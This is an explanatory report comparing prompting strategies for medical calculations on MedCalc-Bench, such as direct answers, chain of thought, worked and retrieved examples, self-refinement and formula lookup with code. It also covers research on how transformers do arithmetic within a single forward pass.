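# Prompting strategies for calculation with language models: direct answers, chain of thought, worked examples, retrieved examples and self-refinement

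## What are the five prompting strategies, and what does a calculation ask of a model?

A prompting strategy is a way of arranging the text sent to a language model in the hope of getting a better reply without changing the model. Researchers often compare strategies on calculations, because most calculations have one right answer and a script can mark them. The five strategies in this report are asking for the answer alone, asking for written steps, showing one solved problem, showing several solved problems that resemble the new one, and having the model criticise and revise its own attempt. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) ran all five on the same medical calculations.

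A language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. It adds one token and repeats the process. The likelihoods depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training. Prompting changes only the input, not the weights, so any difference between two strategies on one model comes from the text the model is continuing.

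*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines a prompt as an input that guides a generative model's output. Many prompts contain examples of the task. A user who writes "Night: Noche" and then "Morning:" can get a Spanish translation without asking for one, and the survey calls this a one-shot prompt because it contains a single example. Researchers say that a model "learns" from such examples, but Schulhoff and colleagues consider the word misleading because an example may only indicate which of its existing skills the model should use. In a calculation, a solved problem might supply a formula that the model never stored, or it might only show which stored formula to use.

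### A problem to carry through: corrected sodium

The problem used throughout comes from *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of medical calculations built to test language models. A 57-year-old man with a diabetic foot has a blood sodium of 127 mmol/L and a very high blood glucose of 527 mg/dL. The task is to calculate his corrected sodium at admission using the Hillier 1999 equation.

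Doctors correct sodium because glucose draws water out of the body's cells into the blood, and the extra water dilutes the sodium there. The measured figure therefore hides how dehydrated the cells are. The correction, as *Serum sodium, tonicity, and risk of dementia in cohort and healthcare populations* explains it, estimates the sodium level that would have an equivalent effect on the cells. The formula is:

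corrected sodium = measured sodium + 0.024 × (glucose − 100)

For this patient, glucose is 427 mg/dL above the baseline of 100. Multiplying 427 by 0.024 gives 10.248, and adding 127 gives 137.248 mmol/L. (Many laboratories write mEq/L instead. For sodium the two units are equal, because each ion carries one charge.)

Doctors had commonly added 1.6 units of sodium for every 100 mg/dL of extra glucose. The newer figure comes from an experiment reported in *Hyponatremia* (1999), in which researchers raised the glucose of six healthy volunteers above 600 mg/dL and found that sodium fell by an average of 2.4 units per 100 mg/dL. The relation was not a straight line. A factor of 1.6 worked well up to 400 mg/dL, and 4.0 fitted better above that, so a doctor might reasonably wonder which factor suits a patient at 527. The question names the equation to use, but all three factors are in the literature,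 and a model may produce any of them.

### The five strategies on that problem

The prompts quoted here are invented illustrations, much shorter than a real test prompt with a full patient note.

A direct answer is a reply that gives only the final result, with no written working.

> A direct-answer prompt might read, "Patient note: man, 57, diabetic foot. Sodium 127 mmol/L, glucose 527 mg/dL. What was his corrected sodium at admission by the Hillier 1999 equation? Reply with the number only."

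In a direct answer, the model has to arrive at 137.248 without writing down 427 or 10.248. This strategy uses the fewest output tokens. In the tests by Khandekar and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote about 8,500 tokens in direct answers to all 1,047 problems, or roughly eight per problem.

In chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its final answer. It is "zero-shot" when the user asks for the steps without showing an example.

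> *Illustration, zero-shot chain of thought:* "[Same note and question.] Work through the problem step by step, then give the final number."

A good reply states the formula, subtracts 100 from 527, multiplies, and adds. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next token, so the model can use 427 once it has written it. If it writes a wrong formula, the later steps build on that error. On the same 1,047 problems, GPT-4 wrote about 217,000 tokens this way, about 25 times as many as for direct answers. Providers usually charge by the token, so the longer replies also cost more.

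A worked example is a solved problem that the user puts in the prompt ahead of the new one.

> This illustrative prompt includes one worked example: "Example. Sodium 130 mmol/L, glucose 300 mg/dL. Corrected sodium by the Hillier 1999 equation = 130 + 0.024 × (300 − 100) = 130 + 4.8 = 134.8. Now solve this one step by step. [Same note and question.]"

Both Khandekar and colleagues and Wang and colleagues took the example from the same calculator as the test problem. This makes the task easier, because the prompt then contains the formula the model needs and somebody has already matched the example to the question. The example also lengthens the prompt. GPT-4's input grew from about 714,000 tokens for zero-shot chain of thought to 1.8 million with the example.

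Retrieval replaces that hand-matching with a search. A separate program turns each stored problem into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings are close together. It then picks the k stored problems nearest to the new one, a method called kNN (k nearest neighbours) retrieval. Wang and colleagues took the method from Medprompt, a package of prompting techniques for medical questions, and set k to 3.

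> *Illustration, three retrieved examples:* "Example 1. Diabetic patient, sodium 130, glucose 300: corrected sodium = 130 + 0.024 × 200 = 134.8. Example 2. Diabetic patient, sodium 140, glucose 180, urea nitrogen 14: serum osmolality = 2 × 140 + 180/18 + 14/2.8 = 295. Example 3. Diabetic patient, sodium 138, chloride 102, bicarbonate 24: anion gap = 138 − (102 + 24) = 12. Now solve this one step by step. [Same note and question.]"

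All three invented examples concern diabetic patients and use sodium, but only one contains the right formula, because problems that read alike can need different calculations.

Self-refinement is a loop in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, without outside information on whether the answer was right. It begins with an ordinary chain of thought, followed by a further prompt.

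> *Illustration, self-refinement:* "Here is a solution you wrote: [solution]. Check the formula, the values taken from the note and the arithmetic. If you find an error, explain it and write a corrected solution. If you find none, reply 'no error'."

In Wang and colleagues' version, the loop stopped as soon as the model reported no error, or after five rounds. The same weights produce both the solution and the criticism, so a model that has stored 1.6 as the Hillier factor may well use the same wrong value when it checks.

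These strategies use very different amounts of computation, which complicates comparison. A strategy might do better only because the model writes more. A simple baseline is majority vote, also called self-consistency, which samples several independent answers to the same question and keeps the most frequent. Repeated runs differ because models usually choose tokens with some randomness. Suppose five runs on the sodium problem give 137.248 three times, 133.832 once (the old factor of 1.6) and 137.428 once (a slip with the digits). The vote returns 137.248. Voting removes scattered mistakes but not shared ones, so it would return 133.832 if most runs recalled the old factor.

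In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule to recompute the reference answers of MedCalc-Bench. They ran five copies of a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on each problem, rounded numerical results to two decimal places, and accepted an answer only if at least four copies agreed. Otherwise, they set the problem aside. This leaves some problems without an answer but gives more confidence in the rest, which suits checking an answer key.

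### Three skills in one calculation

Khandekar and colleagues divide a medical calculation into three skills: recalling the formula or scoring rule, extracting the right values from the text, and doing the arithmetic. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) uses the same division in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* and notes that a failure in any of them carries through to the final answer.

Recalling the right formula is harder than it sounds because medical formulas change. Krohn-Grimberghe found models using a different version of a kidney or liver equation from the one in the answer key. The same mismatch can occur with the sodium factors of 1.6 and 2.4.

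Extraction is easy in the sodium problem, which needs two clearly labelled numbers. Other notes use two names for the same test, or the reader must infer a condition from a measurement. For example, a blood pressure of 160/100 means that the patient has hypertension, even if the note never uses the word. Some notes describe several hospital visits, and using a value from the wrong visit makes the result wrong.

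A model can use the right formula and the right values but still get the arithmetic wrong. In one example from Khandekar and colleagues, GPT-4 had the correct formula for LDL cholesterol and the correct values from the note, and wrote out 215 − 10 − (385 / 5), but gave the result as 142 instead of 128. Other formulas raise a laboratory value to a power such as −1.154, which is hard to do without a calculator.

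A strategy can improve one of these skills without affecting the others. Wang and colleagues had a second language model classify the mistakes of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. It recorded 757 formula errors under zero-shot chain of thought and 295 with one worked example, while arithmetic errors rose from 426 to 455. This is to be expected, since a worked example shows the formula but doesn't improve the model's multiplication. Self-refinement greatly reduced arithmetic errors and slightly increased formula errors. The counts come from an automated judge that could record several errors in one solution, so they are better read as a pattern than as exact totals.

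The best prompting strategy for a calculation depends on which skill the model lacks for that problem.

### What MedCalc-Bench contains

MedCalc-Bench dates from June 2024 and has a test set of 1,047 patient notes, each with a question, a reference answer and a step-by-step explanation. The questions cover 55 calculators that the medical website MDCalc lists as popular, with at most 20 notes for each. Of these, 36 are equation-based and put values into a formula, as the sodium correction does. The other 19 are rule-based and add up points for criteria that a patient meets. The HEART score for chest pain, for instance, gives two points to a patient over 65, one to a patient aged 45 to 64, and further points for other findings.

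| Group | Calculators | Notes | Inputs per calculator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation: laboratory values | 19 | 327 | 2–7 | LDL cholesterol |
| Equation: physical measures | 12 | 240 | 1–3 | Heart-rate-corrected QT interval |
| Equation: dates | 3 | 60 | 2 | Estimated due date |
| Equation: dosage | 2 | 40 | 2–6 | Morphine equivalents |
| Rule: risk | 12 | 240 | 5–31 | Caprini score for blood clots |
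| Rule: severity | 4 | 80 | 3–20 | Pneumonia severity index |
| Rule: diagnosis | 3 | 60 | 3–9 | PERC rule for pulmonary embolism |

The sodium correction is one of the easier calculations, with two inputs, while the Caprini score needs up to 31. Notes average about 530 words, but the dosage notes are only about 30 words long and list little more than drugs and amounts.

Khandekar and colleagues took most of the notes from a public collection of more than 180,000, many of them published case reports. They used GPT-3.5 to select suitable notes and GPT-4 to extract the values, which medical professionals then checked and corrected. They found no suitable notes for 21 calculators, so clinicians wrote them or a program generated them from templates.

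The original grading is based only on the final answer. Rule-based scores and dates must match the reference exactly, while any other equation-based answer passes if it is within 5% of the reference. For the sodium problem, any answer from 130.39 to 144.11 passes, so some wrong formulas can also give passing answers.

Later audits found faults in the reference answers. Wang and colleagues removed 108 faulty or outdated records and kept 940. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the calculators' code, including a misspelt word that left the liver-disease points out of one score for every patient with liver disease. Ye and colleagues estimated that at least 27% of test answers are probably wrong or impossible to compute from the note. They also asked physicians to work 50 of the problems where the original and recomputed answers disagreed most. The physicians matched the original answer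 in 20% of these problems and the recomputed one in 74%. Because the 50 were chosen for disagreement, the 20% is a poor guide to the accuracy of the original answers across the whole set. Corrected versions have since been released, including a "Verified" test set of 1,100 problems, and scores from different versions cannot be compared directly.

A wrong answer key can hurt some strategies more than others and so distort a comparison between them. The code for the Caprini score gave a point to every female patient, whereas the validated rule gives it only for pregnancy or certain obstetric conditions. A worked example that followed the faulty code would lead the model to add the extra point and match the key, while a model that recalled the real rule would be marked wrong. Wang and colleagues excluded all the Caprini problems, so this error does not affect their comparison of the five strategies.

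## How do the five compare on the same calculations?

Wang and colleagues compared the five strategies on the 940 problems left after they cleaned MedCalc-Bench. One worked example gave the highest overall accuracy for every model they tested. Three retrieved examples usually helped with equations and often hurt with scoring rules, while self-refinement changed little. It is harder to tell from their results whether writing out steps beats answering directly, because they marked direct answers more leniently.

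### How Wang and colleagues ran the test

The comparison appeared in September 2025 and covers eight models. Three are Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. The others are Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All eight are now old, and most were already small when it was published.

The cleaning removed every problem from four calculators and some from others. For one heart-rhythm formula, the prompt specified seconds but the answer key was in milliseconds, so no correct reply could pass. Correct replies also failed on 45 problems with negative answers because the key had the upper and lower limits reversed.

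Each model then attempted the problems under each strategy. For retrieval, Wang and colleagues used only Medprompt's search for similar examples. They left out its shuffling of multiple-choice options because a calculation has no options.

Direct answers were graded only on the final result. The other four strategies were graded step by step. Another language model checked the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer, and a mistake in any of them failed the whole solution.

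Wang and colleagues report accuracy separately for rule-based and equation-based problems but don't give the size of each group. MedCalc-Bench had 380 rule-based notes, and the cleaning removed 41 of them, which leaves 339 rule-based problems and 601 equation-based ones. The pooled scores below, which are not in their paper, are averages of each model's two scores weighted by those numbers. For GPT-4o with chain of thought, the result is 43.6%, which matches the one overall score they give for it.

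| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | One worked example | Three retrieved examples | Self-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.0% | 3.1% | 17.1% | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 7.3% | 3.2% | 14.9% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.5% | 20.0% | 56.1% | 33.1% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5% | 7.8% | 22.4% | 22.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.6% | 30.3% | 61.4% | 40.1% | 32.8% |
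| Qwen3 14B | 44.0% | 37.3% | 64.8% | 17.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.2% | 30.7% | 50.7% | 31.4% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 43.6% | 57.1% | 45.7% | 44.9% |

Every model did better with one worked example than with zero-shot chain of thought, by between 12 and 36 points. Sometimes the prompt mattered more than the model. Qwen3 4B solved 527 problems with an example, more than the 410 GPT-4o solved without one and close to the 537 it solved with one. However, the example had an advantage over the other prompts because it always contained the formula that the new problem needed.

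### Equations and scoring rules

The next table splits the same results by type of problem. Each cell gives accuracy on rule-based problems, then on equation-based ones.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | One worked example | Three retrieved examples | Self-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.4 / 0.8 | 1.5 / 4.0 | 14.7 / 18.5 | 2.9 / 16.3 | 0.9 / 2.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16.5 / 2.2 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 12.1 / 16.5 | 3.2 / 10.3 | 2.1 / 6.2 |
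| Qwen3 4B | 23.3 / 26.8 | 9.7 / 25.8 | 49.9 / 59.6 | 10.3 / 45.9 | 9.4 / 26.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.2 / 2.5 | 6.8 / 8.3 | 25.1 / 21.0 | 11.2 / 28.5 | 5.9 / 6.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.2 / 42.3 | 16.5 / 38.1 | 58.7 / 62.9 | 15.9 / 53.7 | 19.8 / 40.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 39.5 / 46.6 | 26.5 / 43.4 | 60.8 / 67.1 | 8.6 / 22.3 | 27.1 / 47.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.4 / 8.0 | 23.9 / 34.6 | 52.8 / 49.6 | 11.8 / 42.4 | 26.5 / 33.9 |
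| GPT-4o | 24.5 / 14.0 | 43.1 / 43.9 | 62.2 / 54.2 | 26.0 / 56.9 | 44.8 / 44.9 |

The worked example beat chain of thought for every model on both types of problem. Retrieval was less consistent. On equations it beat chain of thought for seven of the eight models, by 8 to 20 points, and for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o it also beat the worked example. On rule-based problems it did worse than chain of thought for five models. Two of those drops were six problems or fewer, but GPT-4o fell from 43.1% to 26.0% and GPT-4o-mini from 23.9% to 11.8%.

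Qwen3 14B is the exception on equations, where retrieval halved its score but raised those of the 4B and 8B versions by 20 and 16 points. Wang and colleagues do not explain the drop. A reversal this sharp within one model family might come from a fault in that run, such as replies that ended too early, so it is weak evidence about retrieval.

The worked example did not do best on every calculator. Wang and colleagues also give results by medical specialty for a model they do not name, whose totals match none of the eight above. On the 40 obstetric problems, that model solved 36 with chain of thought and 27 with a worked example. On the 40 clinical pharmacology problems, it solved two with chain of thought, four with self-refinement, 22 with a worked example and 22 with retrieval.

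### Which differences are larger than chance?

Compared with chain of thought, self-refinement changed scores in the split table by −3 to +4 points and pooled scores by −1.3 to +2.7 points. Changes this small could easily be due to chance.

If a strategy's true accuracy is p and the test has n problems, the standard error of the measured score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 45% on 940 problems, it is √(0.45 × 0.55/940), or 1.6 points. The score on another set of similar problems would usually fall within about two standard errors, or roughly 3 points, of the true accuracy. For the 339 rule-based problems, the standard error is about 2.7 points. Khandekar and colleagues reported standard errors with their 2024 results, and some of those for the 40 dosage notes reach 8 points.

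Testing two strategies on the same problems allows a sharper comparison, because only the problems that one solves and the other doesn't matter. GPT-4o solved 422 problems with self-refinement and 410 with chain of thought, a gap of 12. Suppose the strategies differed on 100 problems, with self-refinement right on 56 and chain of thought right on 44. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The gap would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the strategies differed on 36 problems or fewer, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often they differed. The largest gain from self-refinement, 25 problems for Qwen3 14B, is more likely to be real.

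This calculation leaves out noise from some randomness in how the models choose tokens and from mistakes by the language model that marks the steps. A difference of one or two points in these tables is therefore not reliable evidence that one strategy is better than another. The gains from a worked example are far too large to be due to chance.

### Direct answers against written steps

Six of the eight models scored higher with direct answers than with chain of thought. But a direct answer only needs the right final result to pass, while a chain-of-thought solution with the same result fails if the judge finds a wrong formula or input. The scores therefore don't show that writing steps hurt the models.

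Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.7% on final answers and 43.6% under step-wise grading, so the marking alone lowered its score by 19 points. Direct answers lead chain of thought by at most 7 points on pooled scores and 14 points on rule-based problems, so stricter marking could account for the whole lead. GPT-4o scored 17.8% when it answered directly. Compared with 62.7%, this shows that its written steps helped a great deal, although the two figures may not allow the same margin of error.

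The Qwen3 models' direct-answer scores are also in doubt. Qwen3 8B scored 42.3% on equations when it answered directly, three times GPT-4o's 14.0%, which is surprising for a much smaller model that writes no working. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write a chain of thought before the reply. According to NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, a documentation page for the model, this mode is on unless the user switches it off. If it stayed on, Qwen3's "direct" answers came after hidden working.

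Wang and colleagues do not state which mode they used, but thinking was probably on. They ran the open models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, two settings that control how often a model picks less likely tokens. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the same values as the developer's recommendation for Qwen3 4B with thinking, and 0.7 and 0.8 without. This evidence is not conclusive, because Wang and colleagues also used 0.6 and 0.95 for the Llama and Phi models, which have no thinking mode. They also describe Qwen3 4B as a reasoning model and Qwen3 8B as a general-purpose one, though both can run with or without thinking.

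The strategies are easier to compare when they are all marked in the same way. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, ran Qwen3 8B on the 1,100 problems of the corrected "Verified" test set and marked only final answers. The model scored 14.0% with direct answers, more than double that (31.6%) with chain of thought, and 62.7% with one worked example. The direct score is far below the 37.6% in the earlier study. The other two scores are close to those of Wang and colleagues, but that may be a coincidence because the problems and marking were different.

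*Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) reports results that deserve little weight. They come from a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training in writing code for these problems. Its average score rises from 33.4% with no example to 34.6% with one and 36.8% with three. But the scores for all seven groups of calculators rise by almost exactly the same proportion, about 6% with one example and 12% with three, which would be very unlikely if the groups were scored separately.

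### The 2024 results for GPT-4

Khandekar and colleagues found the same order as Zhong and colleagues in the original MedCalc-Bench tests of 2024. They marked direct answers, chain of thought and one worked example on the final answer alone. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, scored as follows.

| Group | Notes | Direct answer | Chain of thought | One worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values | 327 | 14.4% | 26.3% | 51.7% |
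| Physical measures | 240 | 34.6% | 71.3% | 77.5% |
| Dates | 60 | 38.3% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| Dosage | 40 | 15.0% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Risk scores | 240 | 14.6% | 27.5% | 33.8% |
| Severity scores | 80 | 15.0% | 15.0% | 27.5% |
| Diagnosis scores | 60 | 20.0% | 28.3% | 53.3% |
| All | 1,047 | 20.8% | 37.9% | 50.9% |

On physical measures, such as a heart-rate correction, written steps doubled GPT-4's score and the worked example added little. On diagnosis scores, most of the gain came from the example. Khandekar and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-4 had already learned the formulas for physical measures and needed only space to work through them, but had learned the diagnostic rules poorly.

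Chain of thought beat direct answers for six of the eight models in that study. Of the other two, one scored zero with both methods, and Meditron, a medical model, fell from 6.2% to 0.4% with chain of thought. Meditron's developers had not trained it to follow instructions, and its score rose to 26.3% when the prompt included a worked example.

Khandekar and colleagues then had GPT-4 sort the wrong answers by cause. They checked 200 cases and found its sorting 89% accurate. The figures below are shares of all answers, right and wrong.

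| Model and strategy | Wrong formula or rule | Wrong values from the note | Wrong arithmetic | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 35% | 19% | 8% | 62% |
| GPT-4, one worked example | 20% | 13% | 16% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B, chain of thought | 60% | 11% | 13% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, one worked example | 25% | 17% | 29% | 73% |

Formula errors fell sharply with an example, while arithmetic errors doubled. Khandekar and colleagues counted only the earliest error in each solution, so a solution with a wrong formula and a wrong multiplication counted as a formula error. Once the example supplied the formula, the same multiplication counted as an arithmetic error. The doubling therefore does not mean that the example made the models worse at arithmetic.

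### Which errors remain under each strategy

This effect does not apply to Wang and colleagues' error counts for Llama 3.1 8B, because their judge recorded every type of error in a solution. The judge's labels agreed with those of medical experts about three-quarters of the time for most error types.

| Type of error | Chain of thought | One worked example | Three retrieved examples | Self-refinement |
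|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 295 | 477 | 818 |
| Missing input | 308 | 152 | 271 | 716 |
| Wrong adjustment for sex, race or similar | 148 | 44 | 60 | 29 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 82 | 97 | 46 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 455 | 430 | 101 |
| Rounding | 11 | 5 | 54 | 5 |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 301 | 194 | 307 | 370 |
| Clinical finding misread | 305 | 241 | 295 | 118 |

Arithmetic errors are almost equally common with chain of thought, the worked example and retrieval. In the 2024 count, arithmetic errors for Llama 3 8B, a similar model, rose from 13% to 29% of answers. The similar counts here fit the idea that the earlier rise came mostly from errors that formula mistakes had been hiding.

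With self-refinement, arithmetic errors fell by three-quarters, but accuracy also fell, from 7.8% to 6.5%. Most solutions used a wrong formula, so fixing the arithmetic could not correct many answers. The drop in arithmetic errors may also overstate the improvement. Missing inputs more than doubled, which suggests that many final replies contained less working and so had fewer sums to get wrong.

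The error totals do not translate directly into accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B solved nearly the same number of problems with retrieval (209) as with the worked example (211), but the judge recorded 1,991 errors with retrieval and 1,468 with the example. The failed solutions under retrieval contained more mistakes on average.

### Formula lookup and code as a yardstick

With prompting alone, the models lacked some of the formulas they needed and could not do arithmetic reliably. Wang and colleagues built a system called MedRaC to address both problems without further training the models.

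MedRaC stores the formulas and scoring rules from MDCalc as embeddings. When a question arrives, a program finds the closest match and adds it to the prompt. The model then takes the values from the note and writes a short Python program, which the computer runs. For the sodium problem, the lookup would return the Hillier equation, the model would write `127 + 0.024 * (527 - 100)`, and Python would return 137.248. The model does not have to recall the factor of 0.024 or multiply by it.

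This lookup searches for formulas, whereas the retrieval strategy above searches for similar solved problems. Formulas are easier to tell apart. Wang and colleagues tried three embedding models on a bank of 785 formulas, and the right formula was always among the two nearest matches.

The table compares MedRaC with the best of the five prompting strategies. Llama 3.2 3B is missing because it could not write code that ran.

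| Model | One worked example, all problems | MedRaC, rule-based | MedRaC, equation-based | MedRaC, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 14.9% | 35.1% | 68.4% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.1% | 45.7% | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 31.3% | 70.2% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.4% | 46.6% | 74.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8% | 50.4% | 78.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.7% | 50.4% | 72.7% | 64.7% |
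| GPT-4o | 57.1% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 59.6% |

The weaker models gained the most. Phi-4-mini went from 14.9% to 56.4%, close to GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o-mini gained 14 points, but GPT-4o and the three Qwen3 models gained fewer than five each. On rule-based problems, all five of these models did better with a worked example. Wang and colleagues suggest that the example shows how to turn a patient's note into points, while the lookup supplies only the rule.

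Wang and colleagues also removed each part of MedRaC in turn (ablation). The full system scored 64.7%, compared with 53.1% without code and 25.6% without the lookup. Removing the lookup also cut the share of solutions with the right formula from 92.7% to 46.5%. They do not name the model they used in this test. Zhong and colleagues attribute the 64.7% to Llama 3.1 8B, but that model's pooled score is 56.2%. The full system's score matches GPT-4o-mini's pooled score to two decimal places.

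With GPT-4o-mini, code without the lookup did worse than ordinary chain of thought, which scored 30.7%. The error counts for Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this. Code alone cut arithmetic errors from 426 to 91 but left formula errors at 776, and exact arithmetic is of little use when the formula is wrong. The lookup alone cut formula errors to 211 and arithmetic errors to 318. Krohn-Grimberghe also found a gain of about 30 points from putting the calculator's specification in the prompt.

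The benefit of code is harder to measure, because it depends on which model judges the solutions. Wang and colleagues measured how often the arithmetic was right in solutions that had the right formula and inputs. The share rose from 76.5% without code to 97.8% with it when a DeepSeek model was the judge, but only from 96.4% to 99.0% when GPT-4.1 was the judge.

Neither part helped the model much with reading the note. For Llama 3.1 8B, the full system cut formula errors by 78% and arithmetic errors by 83% compared with chain of thought, but it cut wrongly extracted values by only 21% and misread clinical findings by 27%.

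Zhong and colleagues took the same idea further in October 2026. They had GPT-5.5 write one program for each of the 55 calculators and test it on eight solved problems. A version of Qwen3 8B with extra training then only had to fill in the inputs. This method scored 86.7% on the 1,100 problems, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary Qwen3 8B with one worked example.

Of the 146 answers that were still wrong, 80 came from values misread in the note. In one, the model did not infer that a patient taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, had high cholesterol, so it gave him a HEART score of 4 instead of 5. The other 66 came from errors in the programs or the form of the answer. One program searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it found the shorter word inside the longer one and converted the dose of the wrong steroid.

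## What can a model calculate without writing steps, and what do written steps add?

The GPT-4o results from Wang and colleagues suggest that written steps can help a great deal with a medical calculation. They help because of how a language model produces each token.

### One pass through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. To produce one token, the model runs the text so far through every layer once, in order, in what is called a forward pass. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes the information at each position. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model. Llama 3 8B has 32, and Qwen3-235B has 94.

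A layer can carry out many operations in parallel, but an operation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent operations the model can do in one pass. The sodium problem requires a subtraction, then a multiplication, then an addition, and the model must also recall the Hillier factor and find two values in the note.

In a direct answer, the model has to do most of this before it writes the first token of the result. Llama 3 8B writes each whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so it would have to produce "137" in one pass. It would write each remaining token of 137.248 in a separate pass, but it could read only the prompt and the digits already written, which don't include the intermediate result 427. MedCalc-Bench accepts answers within 5%, so the first token also nearly determines whether the answer is marked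 correct.

Researchers have observed models carrying out dependent steps in successive layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, examined how the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found the same order in other models, which resolved the first fact in the lower layers and the second in the middle and upper layers. If a model stores the second fact only in its lower layers, the forward pass has already gone through those layers by the time the model needs that fact.

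Longer chains of lookups need more layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on such chains and found that they worked through them layer by layer. It also proved that, in the worst case, the product of a network's number of layers, number of attention heads, width and numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to the number of lookups. These are all fixed in a given model, so it can handle a longer chain only by using more of the layers it already has.

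### How models add and multiply in a single pass

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up the sum's last digit, 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

The model uses the same lookup in ordinary text. One passage cited volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959, so the year was 1959 + 36, and the lookup for 6 plus 9 helped the model predict 1995. When the researchers swapped in the lookup for 9 plus 9, the prediction became 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. For (4 + 5) × 3, it computed 9 internally, then answered 27. These are selected successes, since the researchers' method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

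Other models also combine a rough estimate of size with exact properties of the answer. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that the MLP layers mainly approximate the size of a sum, while the attention layers mainly compute properties such as whether it is odd or even.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied single neurons in four models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B. In their running example, 226 − 68, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the likelihood of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the model answers 158 because their combined effect raises that number's likelihood the most. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.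 They call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a general procedure like the column subtraction children learn.

Their tests used whole numbers up to 1,000 and a single operation, and they analysed only sums that the model got right. Multiplying 427 by 0.024 is harder, and rules of thumb that work for common small numbers may not work for a decimal factor and a five-digit product.

Multiplication has a further difficulty, which Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set out for two four-digit numbers. Write the digits as a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃, starting from the units. The digit of the product in position k depends on

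s_k = the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

plus the carry from position k − 1. A digit in the middle thus draws on many pairs of digits and on every carry below it. Ordinary text makes this worse, because it starts with the leading digit, which depends on all the carries. Bai and colleagues reversed the numbers so that the units came first.

They then trained small models in two ways. A model that saw only problems and answers got fewer than 1% right, and enlarging it from two layers to 12 did not help. It learned to predict the digits at both ends of the answer but never the ones in the middle. The other model started with examples that included written working, such as 48 + 360 = 408 for 12 × 34. The researchers removed the working a few tokens at a time until only the problem and the answer remained, and this model reached 100%. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored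 the products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the ones it needed.

The successful model had only two layers, so the calculation fits into very few dependent steps, but ordinary training had failed to find the method. A wrong direct answer can therefore mean either that the model has too few layers for the problem or that its training never taught it a method with few enough steps. The score alone does not distinguish the two.

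### How hard a problem can recent models solve at once?

The strongest models can now do most four-digit multiplications without writing steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 frontier models with reasoning switched off and the reply already started with "Answer:", so the models could not write out steps. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% after seeing ten solved examples. In 2025, Bai and colleagues had written that models such as GPT-4 still failed at this task.

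The same Qwen model scored close to zero on expressions with five to seven nested operations. A four-digit multiplication involves 16 products of digits, but a model can compute them in parallel. In a nested expression, the model has to finish an inner operation before it can start the next one.

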